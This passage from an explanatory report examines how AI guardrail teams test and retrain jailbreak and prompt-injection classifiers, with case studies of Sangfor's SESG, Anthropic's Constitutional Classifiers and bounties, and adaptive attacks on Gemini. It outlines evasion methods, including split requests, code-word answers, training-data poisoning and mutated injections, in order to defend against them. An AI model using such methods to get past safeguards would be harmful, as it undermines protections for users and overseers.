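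Weighting can keep alerts from catching a failure confined to one group. If an update made the detector miss all 600 copies, the weighted miss rate would rise only from 20.0% to 20.2%. An alert based on that rate would not fire, even though attackers could now use any version of the template. The pipeline therefore also needs the list of changed verdicts, which would show 570 new misses in one group.

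The groups also have to stay the same between runs. If someone lowers the similarity threshold and the program merges 100 of the distinct payloads into ten groups, the weighted miss rate can change even though the detector hasn't. The team can store the grouping version with each result and recalculate old results when the grouping changes.

Replaying every copy takes more resources than deleting the duplicates, but a sample may be enough. A regression set with 60 of the template's 600 copies, chosen at random, would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of the 30 that get through. Deletion makes more sense in the analysts' queue, where reading the same attack 600 times would waste time. The catalogue can then have one entry with one owner, linked to all the copies that the pipeline replays.

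### Splitting the attacks before making variants

Near-duplicates also have to stay on the same side of the split between training and test data, as they do at Uber. Otherwise, information from the test data leaks into the training data. Such leakage is common in ordinary text collections. Lee and colleagues found that 4.6% of the validation examples in one collection of web pages, and 14.4% in a collection of news articles, had near-duplicates in the training data.

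Gavish writes that Google generates the variants first and then divides them into training and validation sets, but doesn't say whether all variants of an attack go into the same set. If a team divided them at random, it could greatly underestimate how often its detector misses new families of attack. Suppose it has 50 attacks from different families, generates 20 variants of each and holds back a random fifth of the variants for testing. Almost certainly, every attack in the test will also have variants in the training data. If the retrained detector misses 2% of variants from families it has learned and 40% of those from new families, the team will measure a miss rate of about 2%, whereas it would have measured about 40% if it had held back ten complete families.

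Checking for identical texts doesn't solve this. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a test that mixes nine data sources and splits them at random. A hash check found no text that appeared in both the training and test sets, but two invoices that differ only in supplier name would pass the same check. The researchers also ran a stricter test, training on four sources and testing on the other five. That reduces leakage but can change more than the attack technique. The held-out sources include AdvBench and HarmBench, which other researchers use as collections of harmful requests to apply jailbreaks to.

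*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) holds back each dataset in turn and trains a classifier on the rest. The researchers first merged two of their 18 datasets because both came from password-protection tasks with identical system prompts. Otherwise, a classifier could have trained on one and been tested on very similar attacks from the other.

More sensitive checks can still miss overlap. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) found no shared sequences of ten or more words between its training and test data. *StepGuard* (2026) used embeddings and found that at least 99.7% of the instructions in each test had a similarity below 0.90 to the nearest training example. These results make copied wording an unlikely explanation for a good score, but attacks can use the same technique in different words. Attacks can also leak through translation. The multilingual test set in *LlamaFirewall*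 (2025) contains machine translations of the English prompts into eight other languages. If a team trained on the English version of such a prompt and tested on a translation, hashes and MinHash would probably miss the connection.

It is safer to assign each attack family to training or testing before generating variants. The team should then run the generator separately for each set. Simula can use a sample of existing data as a guide. If that sample included the test attacks, Simula might produce training examples that resemble them.

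If each payload combines a technique with a request, the team may have to split both techniques and requests between the training and test sets. Suppose it applies ten techniques to 100 harmful requests, which gives 1,000 payloads. To test new techniques on new requests, it could hold back two techniques and 20 requests. That leaves 640 payloads for training and 40 for testing. The other 320 combine a held-back technique with a training request, or a training technique with a held-back request, so this test can't use them.

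Splitting by family makes the test fairer but less precise. Ten held-out families with 20 variants each provide 200 payloads, but if the detector fails completely on one more family, the miss rate rises by ten percentage points. The team can get a better estimate by retraining several times with different families held out.

Even a separate validation set loses value with use. Google repeatedly adjusts the instructions for its language-model defences to improve their measured effectiveness. If a team does this often enough on the same attacks, it will adapt the defences to those attacks even without training on them. The final measurement therefore needs attack families that the team hasn't used for training or adjustment, such as attacks discovered after it finished its changes. Because Google adds new variants to its measurement data, it has to compare the old and new defences on the same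 version of that data, as Cisco's customers would with their expanded tests.

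## Sangfor: finding misses in live traffic and retraining the guardrail

Google's process begins when someone finds or reports an attack. Sangfor also searches its customers' traffic for attacks that nobody has reported, then retrains its guardrail on them. It calls this system Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails (SESG). The guardrail is a small language model that labels each conversation as harmful or harmless and gives a reason. Before April 2026, staff collected examples, labelled them and retrained the model by hand, and could handle three or four new threats a month. Now people first confirm each threat, and SESG then does this work itself unless it fails twice.

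### Two kinds of threat

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* distinguishes new jailbreak techniques from new harmful topics. A new technique puts a familiar harmful request into an unfamiliar form, such as classical Chinese, a role-play or mathematical notation. Requests on a new topic use ordinary wording, but the guardrail has never learned to block them. The paper's examples of new topics are false claims about which country a place belongs to, dangerous safety advice, and help with gambling.

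Staff gather new techniques from customer feedback, internal attack exercises, research papers and security forums. For each one they write a description and collect at least 30 examples. The developers consider automatic detection unreliable here because techniques vary so much.

New topics come mainly from customers. For example, a bank may notice that the guardrail lets through requests for gambling advice. To find topics that no customer has reported, SESG also gives conversations a novelty score. It uses embeddings to find the ten training examples closest in meaning to each conversation. The score of conversation x is

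s(x) = (1/10) × the sum over these ten examples of (1 − cosine similarity to x).

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. If the ten nearest examples have an average similarity of 0.85, the score is 0.15.

To set the cut-off, SESG scores each training example against the rest of the training data and takes the 99th percentile of those scores. It recalculates the cut-off after each retraining, so that a topic the guardrail has learned no longer counts as new. SESG groups live conversations that score above the cut-off into clusters. Once a cluster has at least 30 conversations, staff decide whether it is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what customers ask about, or noise.

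### What a million conversations would yield

If the guardrail screened a million conversations that resembled its training data, about 1% of them, or 10,000, would score above the cut-off even if none were attacks. The number could well be higher, because live traffic rarely matches training data exactly. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used a different distance measure with the same 99th-percentile rule. Its published precision and recall imply that it flagged about 33 of 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. At that rate, a million ordinary conversations would yield 35,000 candidates.

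Clustering makes this manageable. If 40 clusters reach 30 members and each takes ten minutes to review, the staff need nearly seven hours.

But a rare attack may never reach the staff. Suppose an attack occurs 20 times in every million conversations, and 12 of those score above the cut-off and land in the same cluster. If SESG starts new clusters with every million conversations, the cluster will never reach the minimum size of 30, but if SESG keeps the old ones, it will get there during the third million. The minimum size therefore makes common attacks more likely to reach the staff than rare ones, however much damage a rare one does. The staff can still learn of a rare attack from a customer's complaint.

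The score also measures only how unfamiliar a conversation is, not whether it is harmful or whether the guardrail misjudged it. A harmful question about medicines could get a low score if the training data contains many harmless ones. Sangfor hasn't published how many of its threats the score found, so it is unclear how much the score adds to customer reports.

### Other ways to trigger an update

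In AdaptiveGuard, only an anomaly detector can trigger an update. It measures how far a prompt lies from typical safe and unsafe training prompts in the guardrail's internal representation. In Yang and colleagues' test, it recognised 95.5% of 1,050 jailbreaks, which used ten techniques such as encoding the request or hiding it in program code. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* reports that, on Sangfor's threats, it never triggered an update for the false territorial claims or the dangerous safety advice, because their wording looked ordinary, and flagged only 20% to 60% of the examples of the other four. Sangfor's developers ran this comparison themselves, and AdaptiveGuard was built to find jailbreaks rather than new topics. Sangfor's novelty score is meant to find new topics by comparing meaning, but the paper includes no test of the score on them.

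An anomaly detector also flags unusual but harmless prompts. In their retraining experiment, Yang and colleagues used only jailbreaks the detector had correctly recognised. In a live system, someone would first have to remove the harmless prompts, or the guardrail would learn to block them.

*Lattice* (Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues, 2026) instead compares two guardrails, a set of specific rules written for the application and a general safety classifier. If the classifier flags a conversation and none of the rules does, the system treats the conversation as a possible miss, generates variants of it and uses them to revise the rules. In a test on 100 conversations, the system found eight possible misses and made five changes, and F1, an accuracy score explained below, rose from 86% to 93%. The published algorithm calculates both scores on the same conversations it searched for misses, so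 the improvement on new ones may be smaller.

Lattice can't find an attack that both guardrails miss. Suppose the specific rules miss 20 attacks and the general classifier catches half of all attacks. Comparing them would reveal ten of the 20 if their mistakes were independent, and fewer if they had trouble with the same attacks. The general classifier can also be wrong when it disagrees with the rules. Lattice keeps a change only if F1 doesn't fall, but calculating F1 requires correct labels, which live traffic doesn't have.

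A detector can also retrain without any trigger. Piet and colleagues retrained theirs every week, using its own verdicts on new prompts as labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this reduced the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% without any human labels after the first month. This works while attacks change gradually, because the detector still catches most new ones. But if it misses a completely new technique, it labels those attacks as harmless and then trains on the wrong labels.

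To find such attacks, Piet and colleagues turned their automatic check for working jailbreaks into a monitor. At a 1% false positive rate, the monitor missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks, while the retrained detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks. But the monitor found some computer-generated attacks that the detector had missed. The researchers suggest using the monitor to alert analysts rather than to retrain the detector automatically, because it produces false positives.

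### From a confirmed miss to a retrained guardrail

Suppose staff at Sangfor confirm that the guardrail is letting through requests for gambling advice. They specify that coaching someone to bet, helping them cheat or encouraging them to gamble is harmful, but researching gambling or warning against it is not. SESG uses this description and the examples to generate about 4,000 new conversations in Chinese and English, half harmful and half harmless.

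For a new topic, three language models imitate the confirmed examples. The harmless conversations are all about gambling too, because the guardrail might otherwise learn to block any mention of it. For a new technique, a language model works out rewriting rules from the examples and applies them to requests from a pool of over 100,000. The pool contains harmful and harmless requests, and each keeps its label after rewriting. The guardrail learns from the harmless ones that an unusual form is not in itself an attack.

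Next, SESG checks that each conversation has the right format and label. The model that checks the labels gets instructions based on the staff's description, because a general question such as "is this harmful?" works badly when a betting guide and a warning share most of their vocabulary. For a new technique, SESG also checks that the batch covers all ten of Sangfor's harm categories and that 20% to 30% of the harmless conversations are close to the boundary. If anything fails, SESG sends it back to be regenerated.

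SESG then has the current guardrail judge each conversation eight times to decide which ones to keep. A conversation counts as hard if the guardrail is wrong at least once or its average confidence is 0.8 or lower. SESG keeps all the hard conversations and adds some easy ones so that the guardrail doesn't get worse at what it already does well. For the label that the guardrail handles worse, it adds one easy conversation for every four hard ones, and for the other label, one for every two.

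In an invented batch, 1,400 of the 2,000 harmful conversations and 600 of the 2,000 harmless ones are hard. SESG would keep all of these hard conversations, plus 350 of the other harmful ones and 300 of the other harmless ones, for a total of 1,750 harmful and 900 harmless. Most of the training data would then be attacks that the guardrail tends to miss.

The developers tested this rule on gambling, with 357 harmful and 399 harmless conversations. The counts below follow from the rates they published.

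| Training data | New conversations | Misses | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard conversations only | 2,080 | 36 | 35 |
| All conversations | 4,000 | 11 | 8 |
| SESG's selection | 2,740 | 4 | 6 |

The easy conversations clearly help. The rule's advantage over using the whole batch is less certain, because chance differences between training runs could explain nine fewer errors. On role-play, the two methods performed about equally well. The rule's main benefit is therefore a smaller training set, which matters because SESG adds each round's data to the data from earlier rounds.

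In the final step, SESG always retrains from the original base model on all the data it has kept, instead of training the latest version further. If a round goes wrong, Sangfor can return to the previous version, and the next round won't start from the damaged model.

### The release rule

SESG decides whether to release a new version by its F1 score, which combines misses and false positives. Precision (P) is the share of flagged inputs that are real attacks, and recall (R) is the share of attacks that the guardrail flags. F1 is

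F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of attacks caught, FP the number of false positives and FN the number of misses. On a scale from 0 to 100, SESG releases a version if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and no earlier threat has dropped by more than 5 points. If the score on the new threat is below 90, SESG generates new data. In all other cases it adds a stage of reinforcement learning, which penalises misses more heavily than false positives. A threat that fails twice goes to the staff.

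A guardrail can get a high overall score despite a serious weakness in either its miss rate or its false positive rate. Sangfor's test for dangerous safety advice has 128 harmful and 56 harmless conversations. A guardrail that caught every harmful conversation could wrongly flag 13 of the harmless ones (23%) and still score above 95. One with no false positives could miss 12 of the harmful ones (9%) and also score above 95. The actual guardrail scored 99.21, but the rule would have allowed either result. Separate limits for the miss rate and the false positive rate would prevent this.

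*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) tested a rule closer to this in a simulation, with a five-percentage-point tolerance on each axis of its acceptance test. The researchers added ten kinds of harmful request, ten times each, to a stream screened by Llama Guard 3. The system repaired 79 of the 100 resulting failures, with up to four attempts and 300 labelled examples per attempt. It raised 14 false alarms in 90 runs on clean traffic. The attacks eventually made up 30% of the stream, so rarer attacks would probably be harder to notice.

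Sangfor's rule also compares each version only with the one before it, so it could miss a slow decline, as an alert based on a recent average could. So far there is no sign of one. The score for classical Chinese was 96.65 when the guardrail first learned it and 96.24 five rounds later.

The rule also can't protect against threats that Sangfor hasn't found yet. In the role-play round, the reinforcement-learning stage raised the role-play score from 93.46 to 98.44 and improved the scores on all four earlier threats. But the score on mathematical notation, which the guardrail wasn't trained on until the next round, fell from 73.19 to 68.67. The developers could see this drop only when they later tested the old versions on mathematical notation, because the rule had no test at release that could have detected it.

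### Opposite failures on gambling and role-play

The guardrail that Sangfor had in service at the end of March failed in opposite ways on two of the threats.

| Threat | Guardrail | Attacks caught | Harmless inputs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | Original | 42.58% | 17.79% |
| Gambling | After its round | 98.88% | 1.50% |
| Role-play | Original | 97.38% | 66.87% |
| Role-play | After its round | 97.70% | 1.71% |

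The guardrail missed more than half of the gambling attacks. It missed fewer than 3% of the role-play attacks, but it also blocked two thirds of the harmless role-play requests. A pipeline that alerted only on misses would have caught the gambling problem but not the overblocking. Retraining fixed both, though it barely changed the number of missed role-play attacks, which fell from 33 to 29 out of 1,260.

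The false positive rates don't apply to ordinary traffic. The harmless test inputs include messages that the guardrail had wrongly blocked and, for some threats, difficult cases written by staff, so most customers' messages should be easier to classify. The paper says the harmful inputs are attacks that the guardrail let through, which can't be true of all of them because the original guardrail caught 97% of the role-play attacks. Any test inputs that Sangfor did take from the guardrail's past mistakes make the old versions look worse than they were.

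### Two months in production

SESG repaired 14 of the 15 threats that came up between April and June 2026. With so few threats, the long-run success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to nearly 100%. The repair count also covers only threats that Sangfor found, and nobody knows how many attacks the guardrail let through unnoticed.

A round takes about 16 hours: two for staff to confirm the threat and prepare the examples, five to generate data, three to check and select it, and six to retrain the model. Reinforcement learning adds eight hours. The manual process took 40 to 90 hours. The developers describe this as a reduction to about a fifth, which is closer to the truth for 90-hour repairs than for 40-hour ones.

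These times exclude how long an attack circulates before staff confirm it and how long the review before release takes. If, for example, finding an attack took 12 days and reviewing the new version took two, customers would be exposed for 14.7 days with a 16-hour repair and 16.7 days with a 65-hour repair. To protect customers much sooner, Sangfor would have to find attacks faster.

The developers give detailed results for only six of the 15 threats, which they chose as representative, and they built the six main tests from their own traffic. They also appear to have used the same scores to decide whether a version needed more training, which makes the scores less reliable as a final measurement. The final guardrail scored between 96.24 and 99.22 on all six tests.

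As a more independent check, the developers tested the guardrail on three sets of published jailbreaks, two of which they recreated. Its F1 scores were 94.03, 97.08 and 92.36, but the sets contain no harmless inputs, so a guardrail that flagged everything would have scored 100. Without false positives, F1 is also higher than the share of attacks caught. The score of 92.36 means that the guardrail missed 71 of 500 attacks, or 14.2%.

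The comparison with other companies' guardrails is also hard to interpret. On false territorial claims, eight open guardrails scored between 0 and 27, while Sangfor's rose from 21.56 to 98.98. But Sangfor's harm categories follow the content rules of the country where it operates the guardrail. Other developers may never have intended to block such claims, so their low scores partly reflect a different policy.

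Retraining did little harm to the guardrail's general performance. Between the first and last versions, its scores rose on five of six public tests and fell by 0.24 points on the sixth, where the score had dropped by four points in the gambling round before recovering. The release rule covers only earlier threats, so it wouldn't have blocked a version with a larger drop. The developers also repeated all six rounds with three other base models and got similar results, which suggests that the method doesn't depend on one model.

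SESG has so far handled only single requests and single exchanges. It can't yet learn from an attack that a user spreads over several messages.

### Why people still confirm each threat

A system that learns from live traffic gives attackers a way to influence its training. If 30 similar conversations automatically started a retraining round, someone could send 30 unusual but harmless messages and train the guardrail to block real customers. Sangfor therefore keeps human confirmation, although this slows every round.

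Confirming that each attack is real may not be enough to protect a guardrail from poisoned training data. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested a comparable system in *Rapid Poison*. They found that poisoning about 1% of the training data could make a guardrail flag nearly all harmless inputs of a chosen kind or miss most attacks, even when every submitted example had been confirmed as a real attack. Sangfor's staff check whether an attack works and also define what counts as harmful. But language models then generate and check the training data, and the developers haven't published a test of how well the process resists deliberate poisoning.

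The release rule would probably catch damage that affected many inputs, but it could miss damage confined to a few. Suppose poisoned data made the guardrail block every message mentioning a certain company, and one in 1,000 harmless test messages mentions it. The false positive rate would rise by no more than 0.1 percentage points, too little to stop the release. The team would be more likely to notice the damage if it reviewed the verdicts that changed on a large sample of ordinary traffic, much as Cisco does before releasing a rule.

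Recording which customer and account each example came from would also help. If all 30 conversations in a cluster came from one new account, staff would have a reason to investigate before confirming the threat. If they discovered the poisoning only after a release, they could use the records to find the tainted batch, delete it and retrain from the base model.

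## Anthropic: human testers, bug bounties and rapid repair of jailbreak classifiers

Sangfor looks for missed attacks in its customers' traffic, whereas Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, relies more on people it pays to break its guardrail. The guardrail is mainly meant to stop Claude from helping someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Waiting for real misuse would be dangerous, since one successful attacker could do great harm.

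### Two generations of classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trained the first version of its classifiers from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content. For example, Claude may explain the properties of household chemicals but not help someone obtain restricted ones. A language model writes sample conversations from these rules, then translates and rewords them and applies known jailbreak techniques. To cover a new threat, the developers edit the rules and generate new training data.

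The 2025 guardrail had two classifiers. One checked the user's prompt, and the other scored Claude's answer word by word and cut it off if the score got too high. Later testing showed that attackers could get past the first by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces for Claude to reassemble, and past the second by having Claude answer in code words. Code words worked because the second classifier saw only the answer, not the prompt that explained the code.

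*Constitutional Classifiers++*, from January 2026, replaces the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. The final version also works in two stages to save computing power. First, a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers Claude calculates internally while writing, scores every exchange. This adds very little computation because Claude already produces those numbers. The probe then passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the guardrail combines the two scores.

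A team can't test the probe by replaying stored text alone, because the probe needs the internal activations of the Claude model it protects. A change to that model could therefore change the guardrail's outputs even if nobody changed the guardrail itself.

### What the testers found

Anthropic gave its testers eight questions about weapons and asked them for a universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to all of them. A language model graded each answer against a rubric of key facts taken from an unguarded model's answers. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's. Anthropic called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five questions.

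| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Refusals in production | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, no probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took them 30 hours. It didn't get the model to answer all eight questions, whereas four of the attacks on the 2025 design did.

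The final version has the lowest rate, but a single vulnerability is little evidence that it is stronger than the 2025 design. If the two were equally weak, testers would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would find at most one about 12% of the time. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but a tester may make thousands of them to develop one attack. Anthropic also changed the conditions for the last two systems by replacing four of the questions, paying more for universal jailbreaks and giving testers the old questions with their rubrics. If the old questions and rubrics made testers more effective, the table understates the improvement.

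The results also depend on who does the testing. No bounty tester got fully detailed answers to all eight questions from the two-stage system that had no probe. But experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort.

The 87% drop in refusals that Anthropic announced, from 0.38% to 0.05%, compares two different measures. The first version's 0.38% was the increase in refusals over an unguarded Claude, which amounted to 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but it is the share of all production queries that the guardrail flagged, so it may include real attacks. The table compares all four systems on production traffic, where the final design refused 32% less often than the 2025 design but more often than the two intermediate designs.

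The saving in computing power is clearer. According to the announcement, the new guardrail adds about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4, while the first version added 23.7%.

### When the serving software lets an answer through

During the 2025 tests, the classifier flagged the answers in one report, but a fault in the serving software let through up to 128 more tokens, roughly 100 English words, after each flag. The report therefore looked at first like a universal jailbreak.

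A nightly replay would have missed this fault if it recorded only verdicts, because the verdicts were correct. It could have caught the fault by saving the text that reached the user and checking that nothing followed a flag. Comparing each night's results with the previous night's would not have been enough if the fault had been there since the first run.

Anthropic runs a form of scheduled replay. According to its February *Risk Report* (2026), it regularly sends identical sets of test prompts to Claude on Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own platform, and checks that the guardrail blocks the same content on all three. This would reveal a classifier left switched off on one of them. A fault shared by all three could go unnoticed unless Anthropic also compares the verdicts with known correct answers, as a canary test does.

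Anthropic has not disclosed how often these tests run, how many prompts they contain, whether they check the delivered text or what difference triggers an alert. It also has not published any miss rates from them.

### When synthetic tests look too good

Anthropic's researchers warn that relying only on synthetic tests can lead to overfitting, where a classifier gets better at the tests but not at stopping new attacks. They conclude that people still need to attack the system regularly.

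The first version did well against synthetic attacks, but human testers still got past it. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 5,681 synthetic jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the training data, and the guarded model refused more than 95%. Anthropic then opened a demo to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, The Decoder reported. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws), published the results. Its *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part in over 300,000 chats. Four teams got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a method that worked on every question.

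A nightly replay of the synthetic set would have caught a classifier that suddenly stopped working, but not the overfitting. If the developers had kept adjusting the classifier to that set, its results on the set would have improved. A separate set of human attacks can reveal overfitting. For example, if the miss rate falls from 5% to 2% on synthetic attacks but stays at 12% on human ones, the developers have probably overfitted the classifier to their attack generator.

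Developers can also end up fitting their system to the human attacks they test it on. For the 2026 version, Anthropic's researchers compared classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work they had never used for training, so one person's variants could not appear in both the training and test data. But they also used these exchanges to choose each classifier's weight in a combination, so the results for the combinations may be slightly too good. The effect was probably small for combinations with the probe, since equal weights worked almost as well.

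### Why testers need to see the rubric

Anthropic found that sample questions with their rubrics helped testers submit better reports. Many attempts in the 2025 tests had been of little use because some testers reworded the questions until they were almost harmless, and others made Claude write answers that earned rubric points just by being very long.

Sharma and colleagues replayed a random tenth of the testers' queries on a Claude model without safety training, and only about 16% succeeded. With both classifiers in place, the rate was 0.5%. Out of 1,000 such queries, about 160 would succeed without protection and five with the classifiers, so the success rate on valid attacks is closer to 3%.

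Replaying each new attack once with the guardrail off would keep many invalid attacks out of the regression set, although a nightly replay can't make testers more efficient. A person still has to read the answers to catch padding, because padded answers can score well with or without a guardrail. Showing testers the rubric may encourage padding, so a pipeline should keep some questions and rubrics secret for the final grading.

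### Rapid Response: learning from one example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael et al., 2024), a paper by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, studied how much a guardrail could learn from a single attack. The researchers used six jailbreak techniques against three language models, each with Llama Guard 2 screening its prompts. They gave the defence one or more successful examples of each technique. Another language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per technique, aimed at different harmful requests.

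The researchers tested five ways of using these imitations. The best was to retrain the guardrail on them together with harmless prompts. After one example per technique, this reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% on altered versions of the techniques, such as disguising the request with a different code. The researchers set the guardrail's decision threshold to keep its refusal rate the same, so the improvement didn't come simply from blocking more.

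Text-matching rules written by a language model also worked well on attacks of the same kind, with more than a 15-fold reduction after one example, but they did much worse on the altered versions. This supports Cisco's practice of using rules as a stopgap while it retrains a model.

Without the imitations, the retrained guardrail still let about 12% of attacks succeed, averaged over the familiar and altered versions. With 1,000 imitations per technique, about 1.3% succeeded. Using a more capable model to write the imitations also helped, but less consistently.

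Peng and colleagues chose the altered versions in advance, so the study doesn't show what happens when an attacker examines the repaired guardrail and tries again. They also assumed that the developer could detect successful jailbreaks after the answers had reached users, which has proved difficult in practice. Anthropic's *Risk Report* says the company has given less priority to checking conversations afterwards for weapons-related jailbreaks because the results weren't useful enough to act on.

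Later studies suggest that guardrails can adapt quickly, but not equally well to every attack. Yang and colleagues found that AdaptiveGuard reached its best result against an attack technique after a median of two update steps, but the slowest case took 38. Attacks written in Zulu or Base64 encoding were among the harder ones. Sangfor's one failed repair also involved a low-resource language. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports fast adaptation and an F1 score of 95.8% for a system that checks prompts and answers against three knowledge databases.

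None of these results measures how long a company takes to repair a live product. The *Risk Report* gives no repair times, but it says that Anthropic had fixed every jailbreak it learned of from its bounty and outside testers except the most recent, and that repairs took longer than the company had hoped.

### From a bounty report to the regression set

Suppose a tester reports an attack that got the model to answer seven of the eight questions. The pipeline first has to reproduce the attack on the same version of the model and guardrail, then run it with the guardrail off to check that it is valid. An engineer should also compare the classifier's verdicts with the text the tester received. If the classifier flagged answers that the tester still received, the serving software needs repair, and retraining the classifier would not help.

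The number of attempts matters more here than in an ordinary replay. If an attack works on 20% of attempts, a tester who tries each question ten times has about a 95% chance of getting answers to at least six of the eight. A pipeline that tried each question only once would have about a 0.1% chance of the same result, and staff might reject a real vulnerability.

The next step is to grade the jailbreak's severity. In mid-2026, Anthropic proposed a draft 0-to-4 scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. The level depends on scores for four things: how much the jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets level 0 whatever its other scores. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which staff can raise but not lower.

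A jailbreak's grade can become outdated. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a well-known software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, when nobody else could find the flaw, but every scanner detects it today, so the jailbreak would now get level 0. A pipeline should store the date of each grade and review the grade when circumstances change, for instance when someone publishes a previously secret technique.

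The *Risk Report* says that Anthropic's response to a jailbreak depends on whether it is public, how universal it is, how much it weakens Claude's abilities, what the repair would cost and how the repair would affect legitimate users. A widely known universal jailbreak might justify a broad temporary block that also stops some harmless questions. A secret one that ruins Claude's answers could wait for retraining.

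The retest should cover the original attack, variants that the developers didn't use for the repair, and harmless questions on the same subject. It also needs enough attempts. If the team repaired nothing and tried the invented attack once on each of the eight questions, all eight attempts would fail 17% of the time. With ten attempts per question, the chance that every attempt fails would be practically zero. The person who found the attack should also try again, since they may quickly see a way around the repair. Anthropic runs a dedicated bounty before releasing major changes to its classifiers.

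Finally, the attack is added to the regression set, along with its severity, the number of attempts and the versions on which it worked. Access to these records has to be restricted because they include working weapons-related jailbreaks.

### What bounties find, and what they miss

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) says that approved testers get free access to a copy of the latest model with its live classifiers and can submit reports at any time. The page, dated March, offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, while the February *Risk Report* gives the figure as $45,000. Since May 2025, an average of more than 100 testers have been active each month. Anthropic has also used bounties to test classifiers before their release, and one of its 2026 system cards includes a live bounty for prompt injection.

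Bounties can find unpublished attacks, which automated collection can't. Anthropic pays companies to search public forums and hidden markets for jailbreaks. By February 2026, it knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak for the classifiers it had introduced in May 2025, and these searches had found none in private spaces either. Anthropic acknowledges that the searches may have failed to reach the places where people trade jailbreaks. Its bounty and outside testers had found several jailbreaks by then, and a pipeline that collected only published attacks would have had none of these to replay.

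Cisco's software can collect an attack the night after it is published, but by then attackers can read about it too. A bounty tester, by contrast, may spend days developing an attack, and staff then have to check the report, but the attack can stay secret while Anthropic repairs the classifier. Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers even jailbreaks that Anthropic has fixed. The secrecy protects users, but it also keeps other companies from testing their own guardrails against the same technique.

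Payment influences what testers look for. Anthropic's classifier bounty pays for detailed answers to biological questions and rewards universal jailbreaks most. A tester has little reason to report a crude trick that works on one question, even if thousands of people could use it. The programme covers only jailbreaks of the Constitutional Classifiers, so testers must report ordinary technical flaws, such as misconfigurations, through another channel. Automated collection is biased instead towards attacks that people describe in public.

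A month without reports is weak evidence of security. At the final version's rate of one high-risk vulnerability per 198,000 attempts, 20,000 attempts in a month would have about a 90% chance of finding none. The number of reports may also fall because testers have lost interest. A pipeline should therefore track the number of active testers and attempts, and alert someone when either falls sharply.

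Important reports can come from outside a bounty, as happened with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Before launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others tested its safeguards for thousands of hours, and no tester found a universal jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Their report prompted the US government to impose export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. The model returned on 1 July with an improved classifier, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

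Anthropic said the technique had not exposed any capabilities unique to its most powerful models. That is compatible with the test results, because a narrow jailbreak can work even if no universal one exists. The return came 19 days after the suspension, but its date also depended on the government, so the interval does not show how long the repair took. Anthropic has since opened a channel on HackerOne for reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5.

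## Attackers that adapt: Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-Red

Anthropic's bounty testers can study a blocked attempt and change the next one, whereas a nightly replay sends the same payload every time. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both automated the testers' approach with programs that attack, read the reply and revise the attack. A program or person that works this way is called an adaptive attacker.

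Both companies mainly tested language models and whole systems, so their figures are attack success rates, not miss rates for deployed classifiers. The percentages don't apply to classifiers, but the method does, because an attacker can learn from a guardrail's verdict as well as from a chatbot's answer.

### Why a replay sets no upper limit

Suppose a detector catches 990 of 1,000 stored payloads. If those payloads were a random sample of next month's attacks, the true miss rate would probably be below 2%. But an adaptive attacker rewrites one payload until it gets through, perhaps on the 60th attempt, and then sends that version to 1,000 companies that use the same detector. If the detector is deterministic and every company uses the same settings, it misses all 1,000 copies, while replaying the stored payloads still shows a miss rate of 1%.

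The replay estimates the detector's average performance on attacks that someone has already collected, but an attacker is looking for its weakest point. Adding more stored payloads would make the estimate of the average more precise without bringing it closer to the detector's performance at that point.

Finding a weak point can take very little skill. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a crude injection that succeeded in 4% of validation conversations. A program then made random changes to the injection's spelling and capital letters, keeping the best version at each step. After 100 steps, the injection succeeded in 32%.

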